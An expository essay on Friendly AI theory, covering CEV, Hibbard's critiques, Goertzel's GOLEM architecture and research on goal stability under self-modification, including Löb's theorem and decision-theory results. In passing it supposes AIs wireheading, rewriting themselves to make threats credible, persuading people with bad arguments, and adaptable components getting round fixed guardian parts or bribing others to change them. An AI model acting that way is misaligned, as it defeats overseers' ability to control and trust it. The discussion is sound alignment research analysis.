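U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Ten commandments would at best give the AI rough copies of the first ten parts of human values, and it would completely disregard the other 235. If liberty were the eleventh part, the AI would ignore it and could create the world of *With Folded Hands*.

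He also did not trust anyone to write such a list, himself included. He wrote that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" and deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Even a wise list would freeze the morality of its time. He pointed out that people could still remember when Black passengers had to ride at the back of the bus, and suggested that future generations might be just as appalled by something we think harmless, such as sending children to school.

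This means CEV does not fit the stability reading well. If people turned out not to want an AI to act on their volition, the AI would replace itself with something they did want, or shut down. An AI could therefore be Friendly by this standard and rightly give up the goal it started with. Someone who favours the stability reading could describe the fixed goal more abstractly, as "do what humanity would want", but then we would learn very little about what the AI will do from a proof that its goal is stable.

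### Hibbard's alternative

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, thought that the Singularity Institute was trying to make the wrong part of the AI safe. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he objected that only a superintelligence could apply the three-layer definition, because it would need to know most humans well enough to analyze their minds. Some values have to guide the AI's learning before it becomes superintelligent, and the institute had left those to the programmers. It had also failed to rigorously define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". A rich company or a government could therefore fill these gaps to suit itself.

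Yudkowsky replied the next day that his theory was "confessedly incomplete". He thought a young AI should stay out of the world's affairs, and that if it had to act, it might as well do what its programmers said. He was scared that someone would get the definitions wrong, but selfish companies did not worry him much. He thought anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values would also know how to give it a fair and representative set, and he found it hard to believe that someone with such deep understanding would use it for something "so small and mean".

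Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard is weak because Hibbard was asking about motives more than ability. A company that could give an AI fair values might still prefer profitable ones, and Yudkowsky only guessed about the character of people who understand the subject.

In his next message, Hibbard said that the institute's guidelines tried to control the AI's reflective thinking, including its reasoning about how it came to have its goals. He thought designers should make sure that an AI learned and reasoned accurately, and should otherwise look for safety in its values. He would start with simple measures of human happiness. He compared these to a baby's first reasons for loving its mother, which are touch, warmth, milk and smiles. As the baby learns, it connects these to a much richer set of values. An AI could similarly develop its simple measures into a model of long-term human happiness, and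 its values would evolve as people's did.

Durant Schoon, another member of the mailing list, defended Yudkowsky. He argued that an AI that understands why its values are good can reconstruct them from what it knows about people, which makes those values harder to corrupt. He warned that an AI that follows the letter of a rule about happiness without understanding the reason for it might send out tiny robots that drug everyone into bliss.

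Yudkowsky similarly worried that an AI might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2005) replied in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that such a machine could hardly be superintelligent, because it would be much worse than ordinary people at telling a human being from a drawing. He also noted that Yudkowsky expected his own AI to recognise human screams but did not explain why it would succeed where other designs would fail.

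If programmers defined a superintelligent AI's goal as a certain pattern of pixels, the AI would have no reason to change that goal, even though it would surely know that a drawing of a smile is not a happy person. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012) returned to this point in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, where Muehlhauser wrote that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard's plan could work if the AI's goal referred to happiness as the AI would later understand it. The AI would then have to treat its first crude measure of happiness as a stand-in that it should correct, which is very close to the reflection about goals that Hibbard wanted designers to leave alone.

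By 2005 the two proposals had moved closer together. Hibbard thought CEV was an improvement on the guidelines and similar to his own plan, which was to combine everyone's happiness by a formula that gave extra weight to the future and to unhappiness. He wanted a continuing exchange between the AI and humanity, and understood Yudkowsky to want a single answer calculated in advance. He also doubted that there was a single answer, because any prediction covers a range of possible futures and people might want different things in each. If the AI gave up when it found no single answer, as Yudkowsky intended, nothing would stop someone else from building a worse one.

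### Whether "human values" refers to anything

Hibbard's doubt about convergence leads to the more basic objection that there may be no "human values" for an AI to agree with. Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) briefly discussed this objection in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, wondered where a specification of the AI's goals would come from, given that people hardly ever reach consensus on anything, and thought Yudkowsky's approach had serious conceptual problems. Muehlhauser, who was then running the Singularity Institute, agreed that "Friendly AI may be incoherent and impossible," but favoured working on it anyway, because it might be the only way to secure a good future and because problems often look impossible until someone finds a better way to frame them.

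In a comment under Hallquist's post, Muehlhauser explained that he had meant it might be true both that a superintelligence can benefit humanity only through something like CEV and that nobody will ever make sense of combining and extrapolating human values. He listed some of the gaps in that idea for Hibbard. It is unclear whether infants, people with severe brain damage or uploaded copies of people would count as human. "Values" could mean patterns in the brain's reward system or what people would endorse after reflection. Someone also has to decide how to combine different people's preferences.

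Combining preferences can be difficult even when each person's wishes are clear. Suppose Ann ranks three possible futures in the order A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cath ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This circle of majority preferences is called Condorcet's paradox. No utility function can represent it, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. CEV might avoid the circle because it considers how strongly people care. But the AI would then need a common scale for the strength of different people's feelings, and Hibbard agreed that finding one was an unsolved technical problem.

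Hibbard replied that no solution is perfect but a range of them are adequate. He argued that every reasonable person thinks human extinction is about the worst thing that could happen, so any sensible way of combining their values should rule it out. Muehlhauser answered that many people believe in fates worse than death, and that some philosophers, such as David Benatar, think it would be better if people had never existed. He added that an AI might avoid human extinction and still lobotomise everyone or keep people in zoos. Hibbard conceded only that the value assigned to extinction should be close to the most negative possible, and not always the most negative. He thought the hardest problem was hatred between groups, since some people want others to be subjugated or to go extinct, and that an AI's designers might need to remove such wishes by "semantic surgery".

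The incoherence objection is strongest against the version that requires an ideal extrapolation of human values, because an AI cannot have that extrapolation as its goal if it does not exist. In 2004 Yudkowsky conceded that the problems he was still working on "may be impossible or ill-defined". The objection is much weaker against the low-risk version, because people who cannot describe the best possible future can still agree that a solar system full of paperclips would be a bad one. Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of the journal *The New Atlantis*, argued that theories of friendly AI work only if there is certainty and consensus about how to value different outcomes. An AI could avoid the worst outcomes without that certainty and consensus, though it would need them to pick the best one.

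The version that requires benefit on the whole is in between. An AI that cured malaria would easily qualify. But if an AI gave everyone two hundred more years of healthy life and allowed almost nobody to have children in order to prevent overcrowding, well-informed people might never agree on whether it had benefited humanity.

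## Friendly AI as both at once, and proposals for separate words

Several writers have said that a Friendly AI must both have a good goal and keep it. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave the shortest version in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They argued that self-improving AI might be harmful by default unless someone first worked out how to build one with "a stable, desirable utility function", which they called a Friendly AI. "Stable" covers keeping the goal and "desirable" covers values, though the phrase doesn't specify who must find the utility function desirable. In his exchange with Muehlhauser, Hibbard quoted this passage and objected to the part about desirability, calling it too pessimistic about machines learning human values.

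A LessWrong user gave another user a similar but stricter definition. By this definition, a Friendly AI must keep the same goals however well it comes to understand them and however able it becomes to change them. Reshaping our surroundings to suit those goals must also make those surroundings optimal for humans, so an AI that cured every disease but fell slightly short of the best possible future would not qualify.

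This user wanted the goals to be stable under reflection as well as self-modification. An AI can lose a goal through a bug in a rewrite or by reasoning about what the goal means. If its goal is to serve "the national interest", it might study the phrase for years, conclude that it refers to nothing definite, and need another goal.

Neither definition mentions proof. An AI that had a good goal and kept it by luck would be Friendly under both, but not under the stability reading, which requires provable stability. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky asks for both a guarantee and good values. He expects an AI built with shallow understanding to improve itself haphazardly, and its values to drift, until it is smart enough for guaranteed self-improvement. Its values then freeze permanently, but he still calls it unFriendly. The Friendly AI he wants never makes a change that might alter its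 values. Both AIs end up with permanently fixed goals, so stability alone does not explain why only the second is Friendly.

Two other accounts divide the work into three parts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists its three at the start. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark wrote that a superintelligent AI must learn, adopt and retain our goals.

| Account | Part about stability | Part about values |
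|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser and Salamon | The utility function is stable | The utility function is desirable |
| LessWrong user | The goals survive reflection and self-modification | Pursuing the goals makes our surroundings optimal for humans |
| *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | The AI maintains an invariant as it modifies itself | The programmers choose something nice for it to do |
| Tegmark | The AI retains our goals | The AI learns our goals and adopts them |

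Tegmark separates learning from adopting because someone can know what people want without wanting to provide it. A good con artist, for example, knows exactly what the victim wants. Yudkowsky drew much the same distinction in 2001 between the problem of acquisition and the problem of structure.

The table leaves out one of Yudkowsky's three requirements, designing a framework for invariants that does not automatically wipe out humanity. The reward-seeking AI in his 2005 post shows why this requirement is hard to classify as a matter of stability or of human values. The AI's goal never changes, and its programmers may have meant the reward to stand for pleasing people. The fault is in the formal goal they wrote. The result is bad by human values, but preventing it is technical work, more like the work on stability.

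### One word or two

The case for a single word is that, to produce good results for long, an AI needs both a good goal and the ability to keep it. If an AI has a probability g of starting with a good goal and an independent probability k of keeping whatever goal it has, the chance that it does both is g × k. With g at 10 per cent and k at 99.9 per cent, that chance is just under 10 per cent. Raising k to 99.99 per cent adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point, while raising g to 20 per cent doubles the chance. If researchers used "Friendliness" for k alone, they could report great progress on Friendliness while making people hardly any safer.

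Yudkowsky compared the problem to a revolution. Many would-be revolutionaries sit in cafes writing constitutions and never come near power. He thought that revolutions that do succeed usually go wrong afterwards because the new rulers do not treat people well. He concluded that the makers of a Friendly AI must succeed at every critical stage.

The case for two words is that keeping a goal fixed and choosing a goal are different kinds of research problem. People who use an AI need only one word for a system with both properties, but the researchers who work on each problem have different jobs. Keeping a goal fixed is a problem about programs, logic and hardware. An engineer could check a solution without having any opinion about right and wrong, and the paperclip company could use it too. Choosing a goal involves psychology, ethics and politics, and people might not recognise a correct answer.

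With a single word, an AI with a terrible, permanent goal also gets the same label as one that slowly loses a good goal. The first would be dangerous as soon as it became capable enough, while the makers of the second might get years of useful work from it and switch it off before it drifted far.

This example also weakens the claim that either failure is fatal, since a good goal that changes slightly may still be good. An AI built to follow coherent extrapolated volition might even be right to give up its first goal. The combined reading is therefore too strict if it requires the goal to stay exactly the same. Still, it makes sense to use one word for an AI that people could safely rely on and separate words for the research needed to build it.

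### Goertzel's "steadfast"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then Yudkowsky's colleague at the Singularity Institute, proposed a separate word in March 2010. He made the proposal in a series of four blog posts ending with *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010).

In the first post, on 12 March, he divided the job into three problems. The AI has to pursue its goals rationally, keep to the spirit of those goals as it learns and rewrites itself, and have goals that would benefit people. The combined definitions leave out the first problem. An AI might have the permanent goal of ridding a country of malaria but reason so badly that it drains the lakes people fish in.

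Goertzel wanted the goals themselves to be less ambitious than coherent extrapolated volition. He rewrote Yudkowsky's story about Fred, who wants to kill Steve for reasons he would later reject. In Goertzel's version, Fred wants to marry Susie and says it is because she is smart and sexy. An AI looks into his mind, finds that she reminds him of his mother, and predicts that a more enlightened Fred would not want the marriage. Goertzel expected most people to be very wary of a machine that imposed such a conclusion on them.

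Goertzel's alternative was coherent aggregated volition (CAV), which starts from the goals and beliefs people have now. A program would search for a single set that was logically consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and as similar as possible, on average, to the sets people already hold. Designers would still have to decide how to take the average and how much weight to give each criterion. Goertzel accepted that different groups might argue for different choices.

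On 17 March he turned to stability and called an AI "steadfast" if it keeps the same goals for a long time, whatever they are. The paperclip AI is steadfast. Goertzel preferred not to describe this as a problem about "provably Friendly AI", because part of it has nothing to do with Friendliness or any other particular goal. He added that Yudkowsky of course realised this. (In the post before, he had also distinguished an AI that is Friendly in its internal workings from one that is Friendly in its physical effects.)

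Goertzel then stated two problems: how to give an AI the goal of being beneficial, and how to make an AI steadfast. He required that the solution to the second work for the beneficial goal among others, so a method that could preserve only simple goals, such as making paperclips, would not be enough.

When he wrote the idea up as a paper, he widened the definition of "steadfast" to include an AI that stops acting altogether. Under this definition, an AI can remain steadfast by shutting itself down when it detects damage to its goal, and an AI that never does anything is also steadfast.

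### How GOLEM works

The design that Goertzel hoped would be steadfast is GOLEM, short for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture. He first named it after a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to stand outside it and nag it about its original goals. It is an outer framework that could hold many different kinds of AI, and it has seven parts:

- **Operating program:** the program that controls what the AI does at the moment.
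- **Historical repository:** a record of the AI's past states and actions and of what happened around it.
- **Goal evaluator:** a system outside the AI that scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal. This is the "parent".
- **Predictor:** a program that estimates how likely each possible future is if the AI adopts a given operating program.
- **Searcher:** a program that looks for new programs that do well on whatever measure it receives.
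- **Tester:** a hard-wired program that grades predictors by how well they would have forecast the events in the repository.
- **Metaprogram:** a fixed program that uses the searcher to find better operating programs, better predictors and better searchers, and divides computing resources among these searches.

The metaprogram chooses the operating program with the highest expected utility. The predictor supplies the probabilities for this calculation, and the goal evaluator scores each future.

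Suppose GOLEM runs the paperclip factory, and the searcher finds a program that would make twice as many paperclips as the current one but would delete the tester to free some memory. To prevent this, Goertzel made preserving the framework part of the goal. The goal evaluator assesses the AI's internal state as well as the outside world, so it can give this program a lower score. The penalty has to be large enough that no number of extra paperclips can outweigh it.

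The tester grades predictors against past events, so the AI can't simply pick an optimistic one that forecasts the most paperclips. But two predictors can fit the whole record equally well and still give different forecasts of what will happen when the AI does something new, which a rapidly improving AI would do all the time.

GOLEM can therefore replace its operating program, predictor and searcher any number of times, but its metaprogram and tester stay fixed. This still leaves it a lot of room to improve.

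### The missing theorem and the goal evaluator

Goertzel conjectured that someone could prove that GOLEM would keep its framework while pursuing its goal. The proof would assume that the goal evaluator works correctly and that nobody interferes with the hardware. He said he had got partway through a proof the day before. By 26 March he had sketched some proofs by hand, but he called the theorems "pretty weak" and was in no hurry to type them up.

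The first assumption takes for granted much of what people worried about stability want to know. If something corrupts the goal evaluator, GOLEM will still operate as designed, but towards the wrong goal.

It is also unclear what the goal evaluator would be. If it were another GOLEM, it would need its own evaluator, which Goertzel called the grandparent, and the series would have to end with something else, such as a person or hand-written code. He first planned to use a narrow AI, one with a specialised ability and no aims of its own. Abram Demski asked on a mailing list about the singularity whether a narrow AI could serve as the evaluator. Goertzel answered that it would have to be a giant simulation engine but would not need human-like motives.

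After further discussion, Goertzel adopted Demski's suggestion that GOLEM have a slow base evaluator and that the searcher look for faster programs that gave nearly the same scores. Goertzel thought this would not lead to wireheading, in which an AI raises its own score directly instead of achieving its goal, unless the whole framework broke.

Nearly the same scores may not be good enough, however. Suppose the fast evaluator wildly overrates one operating program in 100,000. If the searcher tries ten million programs, about a hundred will be wildly overrated. The metaprogram takes the highest score, so it will probably choose one of those. The slow evaluator would at least have to check each winner before GOLEM installed it.

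Goertzel thought that the hardest problem was keeping the goal up to date. As the world changes, the evaluator has to revise the details of the goal but preserve its spirit, which he called "a very subjective thing". For example, a GOLEM built in 1900 might have the goal of making sure that every town has good stables for travellers' horses. Once cars arrive, its evaluator could keep that goal, change it to providing car parks, or change it to caring for the horses that nobody rides any more. Someone could defend each choice as true to the spirit of the original goal.

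He suggested that the evaluator could use CAV, so that people's current views would guide the changes. But living with a superhuman AI will change people's views. Goertzel expected such a system to move away from today's human goals in an unpredicted direction. The AI would always obey its evaluator but might still end up pursuing goals its makers would not recognise.

This also blurs the distinction "steadfast" was meant to make. On 12 March, Goertzel treated keeping to the spirit of a goal as a matter of how the goal system is built, separate from what the goals are. Five days later, he made this the function of the goal evaluator, which determines what the goal is.

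### Later versions of the idea

Goertzel kept using "Friendliness" to mean agreement with human values. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) used the word as short for "human-friendliness" and thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness in advanced AI.

The journal version of *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) offered "an informal but careful argument", rather than the hoped-for proof, that the design may be able to preserve its goals while becoming radically more intelligent. Goertzel wanted more confidence that the AI would do no great harm ("almost surely not destructive") than that it would do good ("probably beneficial"). The design still included a narrow AI, which the paper described as a probability estimator.

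Ten years later, in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) had come to doubt that unchangeable components or guardian AIs would work on systems at or above the human level. He argued that the adaptable parts of such a system would find ways around the fixed parts, and that the system might ask, bribe or negotiate with others to change the fixed parts. These objections apply to GOLEM, which has a fixed metaprogram, a hard-wired tester and an outside evaluator.

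Instead, he proposed metagoals, which are goals about how an AI's other goals may change. He also divided the stability half into "goal stability", where the top-level goals stay much the same, and "moderated goal evolution", where they may change, but only at a modest pace.

Some of the metagoals rest on the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be one round of self-modification and d the distance between two states of a system. The theorem applies if there is a number c below 1 such that, for all states x and y,

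d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

With c at 0.5, two AIs that began 8 units apart would be at most 4 units apart after one round, 2 after the second and 1 after the third. They would approach the same final state wherever they began. Goertzel only sketched his proofs, and the theorem can show only that an AI's goals will settle, not that they will settle on the goal its makers chose.

*Goals That Grow Back*, a 2026 post by Goertzel, distinguishes three ways of having a goal. A goal is "stored" if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere in the system, "stable" if the AI cannot drift away from it by deliberately changing itself, and "possessed" if the AI would regrow it after someone deleted the sentence. His example is honesty, which in a person is spread through habits, memories and relationships, so no single deletion would remove it. A paperclip AI could possess its goal in this sense. Goertzel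 treats as a further question whether persistence is "the same as goodness, or just stubbornness".

### Which half is harder

In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that maintaining an invariant was the easiest of his three requirements, at least in theory. In 2010 Goertzel thought that preserving a formally defined goal was "probably not that hard" if designers placed fairly limited restrictions on self-modification. Both therefore thought the main difficulty was the goal itself. Yudkowsky worried most that a formal goal would turn out to mean something lethal, while Goertzel worried most that the goal would have to change with the world.

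Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed more about how strong a guarantee of stability to seek. Yudkowsky wanted a deductive guarantee for an AI that might redesign itself drastically. Goertzel was willing to hard-wire some parts of the AI, and conceded that the problem might be hard if the AI could change everything about itself. He was also content with an AI whose good behaviour was statistically predictable.

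Both probably underestimated the stability half. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later had to deal with the obstacle from Löb's theorem, and by 2024 Goertzel thought that no general and realistic method would fully guarantee that goals survive open-ended self-modification. Agreement with human values is also unsolved, so stability is not necessarily the harder half.

The ranking also depends on how one classifies Yudkowsky's third requirement, designing a safe framework for invariants, which he called "the hard part". If it counts as work on values, because it concerns whether pursuing the goal would achieve what people meant, then he and Goertzel agreed that values were harder. But it could also count as work on stability, because it concerns what kind of goal an AI can formally preserve. In that case, both the easiest and the hardest problem in Yudkowsky's account are stability problems.

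## Can goal stability be achieved and proved?

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI judges a proposed new goal by its present one. This gives a reason why an AI would want to keep its goal, but does not show that it would succeed. It could still lose the goal by installing a rewrite of itself that it has misunderstood. Most of the mathematics of goal stability is about what an AI would have to know about a rewrite, or about its own future decisions, before it could trust them.

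### Wanting to keep a goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a general version of the argument in 2008. As Goertzel and Pitt summarise it, any advanced AI will very likely try to be rational, protect itself, acquire resources and preserve its utility function. It will also avoid "counterfeit utility", a high score on its utility function without real success, as in wireheading.

The argument has exceptions, because changing a goal is sometimes a good way to achieve it. Suppose a rival company plans to wreck the paperclip factory. The AI could threaten ruinous retaliation, but the rival would not believe the threat, because retaliating would use up steel and make no paperclips. If the AI could visibly rewrite itself to value revenge for its own sake, the rival might stay away and the factory would make more paperclips.

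Tom Everitt and colleagues formalised Omohundro's argument in 2016. They found that it holds for an AI that foresees the effects of changing itself and also judges the future by its current utility function. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes such results as conditional ones about idealised agents. To see why both conditions matter, suppose the paperclip AI could replace its goal with one that gives every outcome a score of a trillion:

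- An AI that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then expects a score of a trillion. It makes the change and stops caring about paperclips.
- An AI that judges the future by its current utility function, but does not foresee the effects of changing itself, would not seek out the new goal. It might still delete a file to free some memory without realising that the file contains its goal.
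- An AI that meets both conditions predicts that the new goal would lead to hardly any paperclips, so it refuses.

### Who would prove it, and to whom

"Provably Friendly" can mean three things. People might prove, before switching an AI on, that it will be Friendly. An AI might prove to itself that its next version will be Friendly, perhaps in a way that no human could follow. Or an AI might prove to people that it is Friendly, which is harder than persuading them, since a clever AI might persuade them with a bad argument.

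People could use a simple program to check an AI's proof, as in chip design, but they would still need to understand what the proof showed. The paperclip company's AI might correctly prove that it will always maximise a certain function, but if that function is a thousand pages long, the company may have little idea what the proof guarantees.

The mathematics mostly concerns an AI that has to justify trusting its own later versions. People who want to prove something about the first version need this too, because their proof has to cover how that version will choose the next. *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* quotes a comment to Goertzel in which Yudkowsky repeated that such a proof would cover only the AI's own thinking. Goertzel gave the extreme example of aliens who annihilate any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000. An AI that passed this threshold could do everything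 its makers had proved it would do and still cause humanity's extinction.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

According to LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an agent "tiles" itself when it builds a similar agent, which builds another, and so on. The name comes from the way tiles repeat across a floor. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an AI that acts only on proofs could approve a successor that works the same way.

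Let T be the system of axioms and rules in which the AI writes its proofs, and assume that T is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Let □φ stand for "T proves φ". The problem arises in five steps:

1. The first AI takes an action only if T proves that the action serves its goal, G.
2. It considers building a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. Because the successor is cleverer, the first AI cannot work out in advance everything it will do.
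3. The first AI does know that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b serves G".
4. To approve the successor, the first AI has to conclude that b really does serve G. It therefore needs T to prove □φ → φ, where φ is "b serves G". In words, if T proves the statement, the statement is true.
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

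The first AI can therefore trust a proof by its successor only when it could already prove the same conclusion. It would have to check for itself that every action its successor might take serves the goal, so it could not use the successor's greater intelligence. It also cannot adopt a general rule that everything T proves is true. That rule would cover the statement 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove 0 = 1.

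Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is that no consistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. If "φ is false" is added to T as an axiom, the enlarged system can prove that T does not prove φ. It can therefore prove that adding "φ is false" to T leads to no contradiction, which means it can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

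One way to avoid this problem is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₁ consist of T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. An AI that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, but that successor cannot approve another that uses T₀, only one that uses a weaker system. An AI that starts a hundred levels above T₀ can therefore have only a hundred generations of successors, which is too few if it needs to rewrite itself a billion times.

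If the paperclip AI accepted only successors whose actions it could prove safe, the obstacle would make it reject most of the upgrades its makers wanted, but its goal would not drift. The danger is that its makers would then relax the rule.

If the engineers believe that T proves only true statements, they can conclude, unlike the AI, that a whole line of AIs using T would serve the goal, because each action would come with a proof. Adding this belief to the AI as an axiom would not help, because the AI would then use a stronger system, T₁, and would have the same trouble with a successor that used T₁. The engineers could instead wire the AI to accept any successor with the same proof checker, much as GOLEM keeps some of its parts fixed. But the AI would then accept the successor without having concluded that it would serve the goal, and could never improve the checker.

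### Ways round the obstacle

Parametric polymorphism adds a counter, κ, to the rules. It is a whole number whose value the rules leave unspecified. If κ is above zero, then under these rules whatever they prove is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. Every generation can therefore use the same written rules, and none has a visibly weaker system than its parent. But the guarantee holds only if κ is large enough for the number of rewrites the AI will make, and the rules don't establish that it is. If κ were 100, the trust would run out after about a hundred steps.

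Another approach is to use probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not go on to show that any agent would tile. In the same year Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, showed that a system can consistently have nearly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Their reflection principle says:

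if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

For example, if the system assigns rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71. It can be certain of any range around 0.7, however narrow, but not always of the exact value.

This small vagueness prevents a paradox about the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below one half." If the system's probability for the sentence were below one half, the system would be certain of that, and so would give the sentence a probability of 1. If the probability were above one half, the system would be certain that the sentence was false and give it a probability of 0. Both cases are contradictions, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the system cannot determine whether it is exactly one half or very slightly less.

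*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls probabilistic reflection a "partial circumvention" of the obstacle. No practical computer could run Christiano and colleagues' system. If a cruder method left an AI 99.999 per cent sure of each successor, the small risks would build up over many rewrites.

Logical induction, published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A computer can run it, at least in principle, and the probabilities improve the longer it runs. An ordinary test of rationality is whether a bookmaker could offer someone a set of bets that they would accept but that would be certain to lose them money. This test is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker who has done more mathematics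 can always win. Logical induction requires only that the reasoner not be easy to exploit, where ease depends on how complicated the betting strategy is and how much calculation it needs.

A logical inductor can reason sensibly about its own beliefs, which an AI needs to do when it decides whether to trust its later self. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with this research, mentions a "limited tiling result" for a decision theory that uses logical induction. But an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not had time to correct them. An AI that made permanent choices based on those beliefs might commit itself to something foolish.

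### The 2025 theorem

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport studied agents that maximise expected utility and do not need proofs before they act. These agents use updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under this theory, an agent should do what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

Their example shows why this helps with stability. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After you see heads, paying only loses you $10. An ordinary agent would then refuse to pay, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless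 agent would pay, so it has no reason to rewrite itself. It also wouldn't need to rewrite itself to make a threat of retaliation believable, as the paperclip AI did when its rival threatened the factory.

In UDT 1.1, one of two versions of Dai's theory, the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation at once. Demski and colleagues easily prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its results depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. They find this proof unsatisfying because the agent has already made every decision and does not have to trust a later self. A powerful AI could not plan everything in advance.

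In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each response separately and does not know what it will choose in other situations. Their main theorem says that this agent, too, never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. It rests on five assumptions:

- **Limited changes:** each self-modification alters the agent's response in exactly one other situation, and cannot make it modify itself again.
- **Fairness:** forcing a response by self-modification has the same value as choosing that response freely.
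- **Self-knowledge:** the agent knows that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, though not what it will choose.
- **Coordination:** the best response in one situation remains the best when the agent also takes its other response into account.
- **Faith in its choices:** when the agent expects to pick the best option later, it values that future choice at least as highly as the best option deserves, even though it does not yet know which option that is.

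The last assumption is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". The theorem does not cover an AI that replaces its whole program and so changes its responses in a vast number of situations.

The conclusion is also weaker than goal stability. An agent that never strictly prefers to change itself may still do so when changing and staying the same are equally good. The theorem concerns only what the agent prefers, so it would not prevent a bug from changing the agent's goal.

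*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about faith in future choices by letting the agent misjudge how good those choices will be, as long as it learns from experience. Under further assumptions about how the agent learns and how its choices fit together, any preference it has for modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over time.

This condition limits only an average, which is not enough to protect a goal. An agent that badly wanted to change itself on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would satisfy it. The agent would want this 10 times in the first thousand rounds and 30 times in the first billion, so the average would approach zero, but the desire would keep returning. If the agent changed its goal even once, it might never change it back. Demski and colleagues had noticed the related difficulty that an agent cannot learn from experience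 how good a permanent change is, because it never finishes seeing the consequences.

More recently, Abram Demski has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and now models trust with two logical inductors, according to his page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. One inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and the other for progress by AI, and he asks when the first should trust the second. This moves the work toward the problem of whether people should trust an AI, and away from the original problem of whether an AI can trust its own next version. Neither line of work has produced a stability proof for an AI that anyone could build.

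### The goal can be almost anything

The argument from Löb's theorem represents the goal by the letter G, and the 2025 theorem represents it by a quantity called u. The 2025 proof works equally well whether u is the number of paperclips or a measure of human flourishing. MIRI's researchers accordingly treated stability and the choice of goal as separate problems. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* covers reasoning about smarter successors in a chapter on highly reliable agent designs and the specification of values in its own chapter.

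However, the theorem does not cover every goal. Its fairness assumptions require the agent's utility to depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. The number of paperclips usually meets this requirement, but human values may not. Suppose people want an AI companion to be sincere, and not just to behave as if it were. Two designs that behave identically could then have different utilities, and the theorem would not apply. Goal stability might therefore be easier to prove for a paperclip maker than for an AI that cares about everything people care about.

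### Rice's theorem and self-modification

Rice's theorem, from 1953, says that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some people concluded that nobody could prove an AI Friendly. Yudkowsky replied that engineers can choose designs they understand. Two papers from 2026 later applied Rice's theorem, or very similar arguments, to self-modifying AI systems.

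Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update to an AI. They call the gate sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

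They accept that this result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and they have checked their main theorems with the proof-checking language Lean. They also show that even a randomized gate cannot give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time for every possible update.

An AI needs only a sound gate to keep its goal. A gate that rejects every update is sound but useless. A more useful gate could accept an update only if it came with a valid proof. This gate would reject the contrary update that Moser and colleagues construct, because that update would have no valid proof. The rejection would make the update an improvement, so the AI would miss one upgrade but keep its goal.

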